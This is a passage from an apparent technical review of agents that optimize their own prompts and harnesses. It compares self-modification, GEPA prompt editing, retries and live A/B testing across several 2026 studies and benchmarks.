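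These scores are clearer evidence for testing drafts than for self-modification. The version with both abilities scored only 1.2 points above the one that could just test drafts, which is within the noise. The full VERSE experiments also gave mixed results on self-modification. Averaged over the four optimizers, the versions that could rewrite themselves scored 37.0% on the Python tasks, while those with fixed instructions scored 37.9%. On the newer tasks, the self-modifying versions scored higher, at 34.0% compared with 30.7%.

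Self-modification did change how the optimizers worked. The self-modifying optimizers included a task that the agent already solved in 34 of their 81 draft trials, to see whether the edit would break it. The fixed optimizers did this in 2 of 89. When a trial showed that a draft fixed nothing, the self-modifying optimizers revised it 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the fixed ones. But their drafts were no more likely to fix a target in the first place, since about one in ten did so in both groups.

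Hyperagents, another 2026 design, puts the task agent and the post-mortem agent in one editable program. The failure in VERSE's first study suggests a particular risk for this design, because a faulty edit could damage the agent that has to find the fault.

### A research agent that improved on new topics

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, report a clearer gain on unseen tasks. One part of their agent searches a fixed collection of documents, and the other plans and writes a report with citations. The researchers used GEPA to edit the system prompt of each part. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and the stronger GPT-5.5 wrote the edits.

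GEPA learned from 24 questions and chose among prompts using another 24. The researchers then tested the original and edited prompts on 500 questions, all on topics that neither smaller set covered. The score for each report was

*R* = *A* × (weighted sum of four citation scores),

where *A* is 0 if the answer is wrong, whatever the quality of the citations. The citation scores measure whether each link exists, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether the numbering is correct.

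The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.107. The score improved on 287 questions, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. Some of the 147 losses are probably due to chance, because the comparison used only one report per prompt for each question. Two more runs of GEPA raised the average score by 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky search.

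Most of the gain was in the citations. On a subset of 200 questions, the score for citing sources that support the specific claim rose from 0.53 to 0.62, while the score for correct answers rose only from 0.895 to 0.925. The edited agent also used about 32% more tokens per question in a small test, mostly because it read more material. Lumer and colleagues did not give the agent with the original prompt the same extra tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading more.

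The gain on the validation questions was 0.202, more than two and a half times the gain on new topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to choosing the best of several prompts on 24 questions with a noisy judge, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. They don't consider memorization the main cause, because the edited prompt gained only 0.090 on the training questions it contained, about the same as on new topics. Those questions and their answers took up nearly half of the prompt, making it longer for no benefit.

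The researchers deleted the memorized material from GEPA's prompt and kept only the general rules, such as checking that a page supports the exact claim before citing it. On 100 new questions, the shorter prompt gained 0.047 and the full prompt gained 0.083. This suggests that a person could write most of the useful part by hand, though someone starting from nothing might not have thought of these rules. With only 100 questions, the confidence interval for the shorter prompt's gain includes zero.

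The type of feedback made a large difference. In a separate comparison, GEPA raised scores on new topics by 0.075 when it received a written explanation for each part of the score. When it received only a single number, the edited prompts scored 0.021 lower than the original. Each figure averages two runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. More precise scoring and repeated scoring did not increase the gain.

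Other studies also question how much the search contributes. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes a method in which a coding agent reads a whole collection of traces once and writes a new prompt, with no further runs and no acceptance gate. The paper claims that this pass costs about $1.60 and, on four agent benchmarks, matches or beats optimizers that test many candidates. For agents that write mathematical proofs, *RocqSmith* (2026) found that elaborate prompt optimizers did not consistently beat simpler ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt was the most dependable method. Some of the automatically designed agents relied on brittle, hard-coded rules that suited the training data.

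A single pass uses few resources, but it doesn't show whether the new prompt is better. In VERSE's first study, a plausible but faulty harness that an optimizer wrote after reading the traces would have gone undetected without the validation tasks.

### Spending the same compute on retries

A post-mortem loop runs the task agent many times, and some tasks will succeed just because the agent has had more attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether editing the harness does better than using those attempts directly. They gave four methods a budget of five attempts per task:

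- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts with the original harness.
- *Sequential refinement* makes five attempts in a row, each with a summary of the previous one.
- *Harness evolution* runs all the tasks, edits one shared harness, and repeats.
- *Harness scaling* edits a separate harness for each task between attempts.

The experiment used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with AHE as the system for shared edits. The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the middle column, the methods have no access to the task's tests, so the agent must judge its own work. In the last column, the methods can see the test results, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes.

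| Method | Final answer correct, no tests available | At least one of five attempts correct, tests available |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The original harness succeeded on about 68% of single attempts. Without tests, the shared edits brought no gain on average, and they lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, the edited harness succeeded on 69.7% of single attempts, compared with 67.6% for the original. Simple retries did better in both settings.

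With parallel sampling, the agents solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but a single attempt succeeded only 67.6% of the time, which suggests they were inconsistent. A task with mixed results can fail at most four of its five attempts. If the average success rate was the same in both measurements, the 14.4-point gap means that at least 14.4 / 0.8 = 18% of the tasks had mixed results. The agents therefore solved at most 64% of the tasks in all five attempts.

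In a further experiment, the researchers divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for writing edits, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. The average score on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after editing. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. A test of 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of five points, so this result doesn't prove that the edits were useless. But it is some evidence that the larger gains researchers often report on the tasks such systems learned from don't carry over fully to new tasks.

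Retries compare less well with edits outside a benchmark, because they require extra runs on every new task, while the runs needed to develop an edit happen only once. In the VERSE study, Meta-Harness ran the task agent 1,326 times. Four extra attempts per task would add up to the same number after about 330 tasks. The shop, with 1,000 conversations a day, would handle that many in about a third of a day. Retries also require a way to recognize the best attempt, and they are unsafe for actions such as refunds. They are still the right baseline for testing a claim that edits have made the agent more capable.

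Wang, Zhu and colleagues found a setting where agents that could edit their own harness outperformed those with a fixed one on the same budget. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar visual games by playing them. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how efficiently it completes them compared with people. With 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could edit its memory, tools and instructions as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools to compare successive screens and track routes, which helped raise GPT-5.6 Terra's score in one game from 11.8 to 100.

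On five longer strategy and simulation games, the average gains were smaller, at 13% for Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4. In both experiments, the agent edited a harness for one game and was scored on that same game. This is a fair test of adapting to a hard problem, but it doesn't show that the edited harness would help with a different one.

### Where gains recur

A poor starting prompt leaves the most room for improvement. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) optimized agents for five kinds of task in a simple grid world, such as finding an object or placing it next to another. They tested the optimized agents on new layouts, with 120 attempts for each kind of task. When the starting prompts already contained useful advice, average success rose from 65.5% to 79.2%. On the hardest task, a standard agent never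 succeeded, while the best optimized agent succeeded 72.5% of the time.

The second figure reflects the combined effect of two changes, because the optimized agent also split the work between one model call that describes the scene and another that chooses the action. The optimizer was also given a description of how the world works that was missing from the task agent's instructions. Some of the apparent learning from failures may therefore be the optimizer passing on information that a person had written down.

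A weak starting agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for these loops to help. STRACE improved agents that experts had designed, while AHE gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench when it started from a harness with a single command-line tool. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a harness is already enough for most tasks the models can solve there, and that the remaining failures therefore come from the models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) similarly argues that better prompts can correct how a model approaches a task but can't supply knowledge it lacks. In its tests, prompt search produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy on leading reasoning models, and all six methods tied on 190 very hard exam questions.

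Gains are also more likely when many failures have the same cause, because unrelated mistakes each need a separate edit, and each edit could cause a regression. In the VERSE study, one editing tool repaired all the garbled code changes. Most of the weak citations in Lumer and colleagues' study came from sources on the right topic that didn't support the exact claim, which a general rule could address. DAAF's customer-service tasks depended mostly on one support procedure, and the shop's April orders also fit this pattern.

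A shared fault may lie in the task agent's tools, and an optimizer that reads traces can sometimes repair it. *AT-AT* (2026) edits only those tools. Its edits improved held-out scores, averaged over five models, in two of three customer-service domains.

Finally, the post-mortem agent needs trustworthy, specific feedback. Software tests, games, and judges that explain each part of their scores can provide it automatically. Without such a check, the agent has only its own reading of the trace. In that setting, GPT-5.4 lost more than five points on Terminal-Bench, and the self-modifying version of Meta-Harness never improved on its starting point.

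### Evidence from deployed products

A live product is a harder test because customers ask things that no benchmark covers, but it rarely has a comparison group. If the shop accepts ten edits in March and complaints fall in April, the edits may have helped, but the drop could also come from a quieter month, a new version of the model or a clearer returns page. The accounts from LangChain and Pydantic describe how their systems work but don't report results against a comparison group.

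Some deployed systems avoid automatic changes. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a live customer-service agent whose system never rewrites prompts or rules directly from traces. Instead, it queues the traces for people to review and adds them to sets of conversations for replay. When the agent can't resolve a problem, a human support worker takes over and marks which evidence would have answered the question, so ordinary support work produces labelled failures. This design makes changes easier to audit and reverse, which is not the same as a measured gain in reliability.

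*Stochastic Prompt Optimization via Agent-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a system that runs controlled comparisons of prompts in a live product. The system is also called SAGE but is unrelated to the acceptance gate of that name. It reads recent conversations and writes up to three new prompts that pass a clinical review. It then randomly assigns users to the current prompt or one of the new ones for about 48 hours and measures how many come back the next day. Prompts that do worse on tests of safety or flattery can't win, however many users return. Because assignment is random, a busy weekend or a change of model affects every group alike.

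The measure is a poor substitute for reliability, though, because a customer who is wrongly told "30 days" may well return the next day. The selection rule is also subject to the optimizer's curse, since it promotes the new prompt with the largest positive difference. Testing the winning prompt against the old one for another cycle, with newly assigned users, would give a less biased estimate of the improvement.

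The shop could adapt this design by assigning customers at random to the old or the new version and having someone check a sample of conversations from each group against the policy, without knowing which version produced them. A third group could get the old version with a second model call that checks each answer, at about the same running cost as the new version. This would show whether the edits do better than spending more on each conversation. To measure consistency, the shop would also need to replay a set of saved conversations at least five times with each version and count how many come out right every time.
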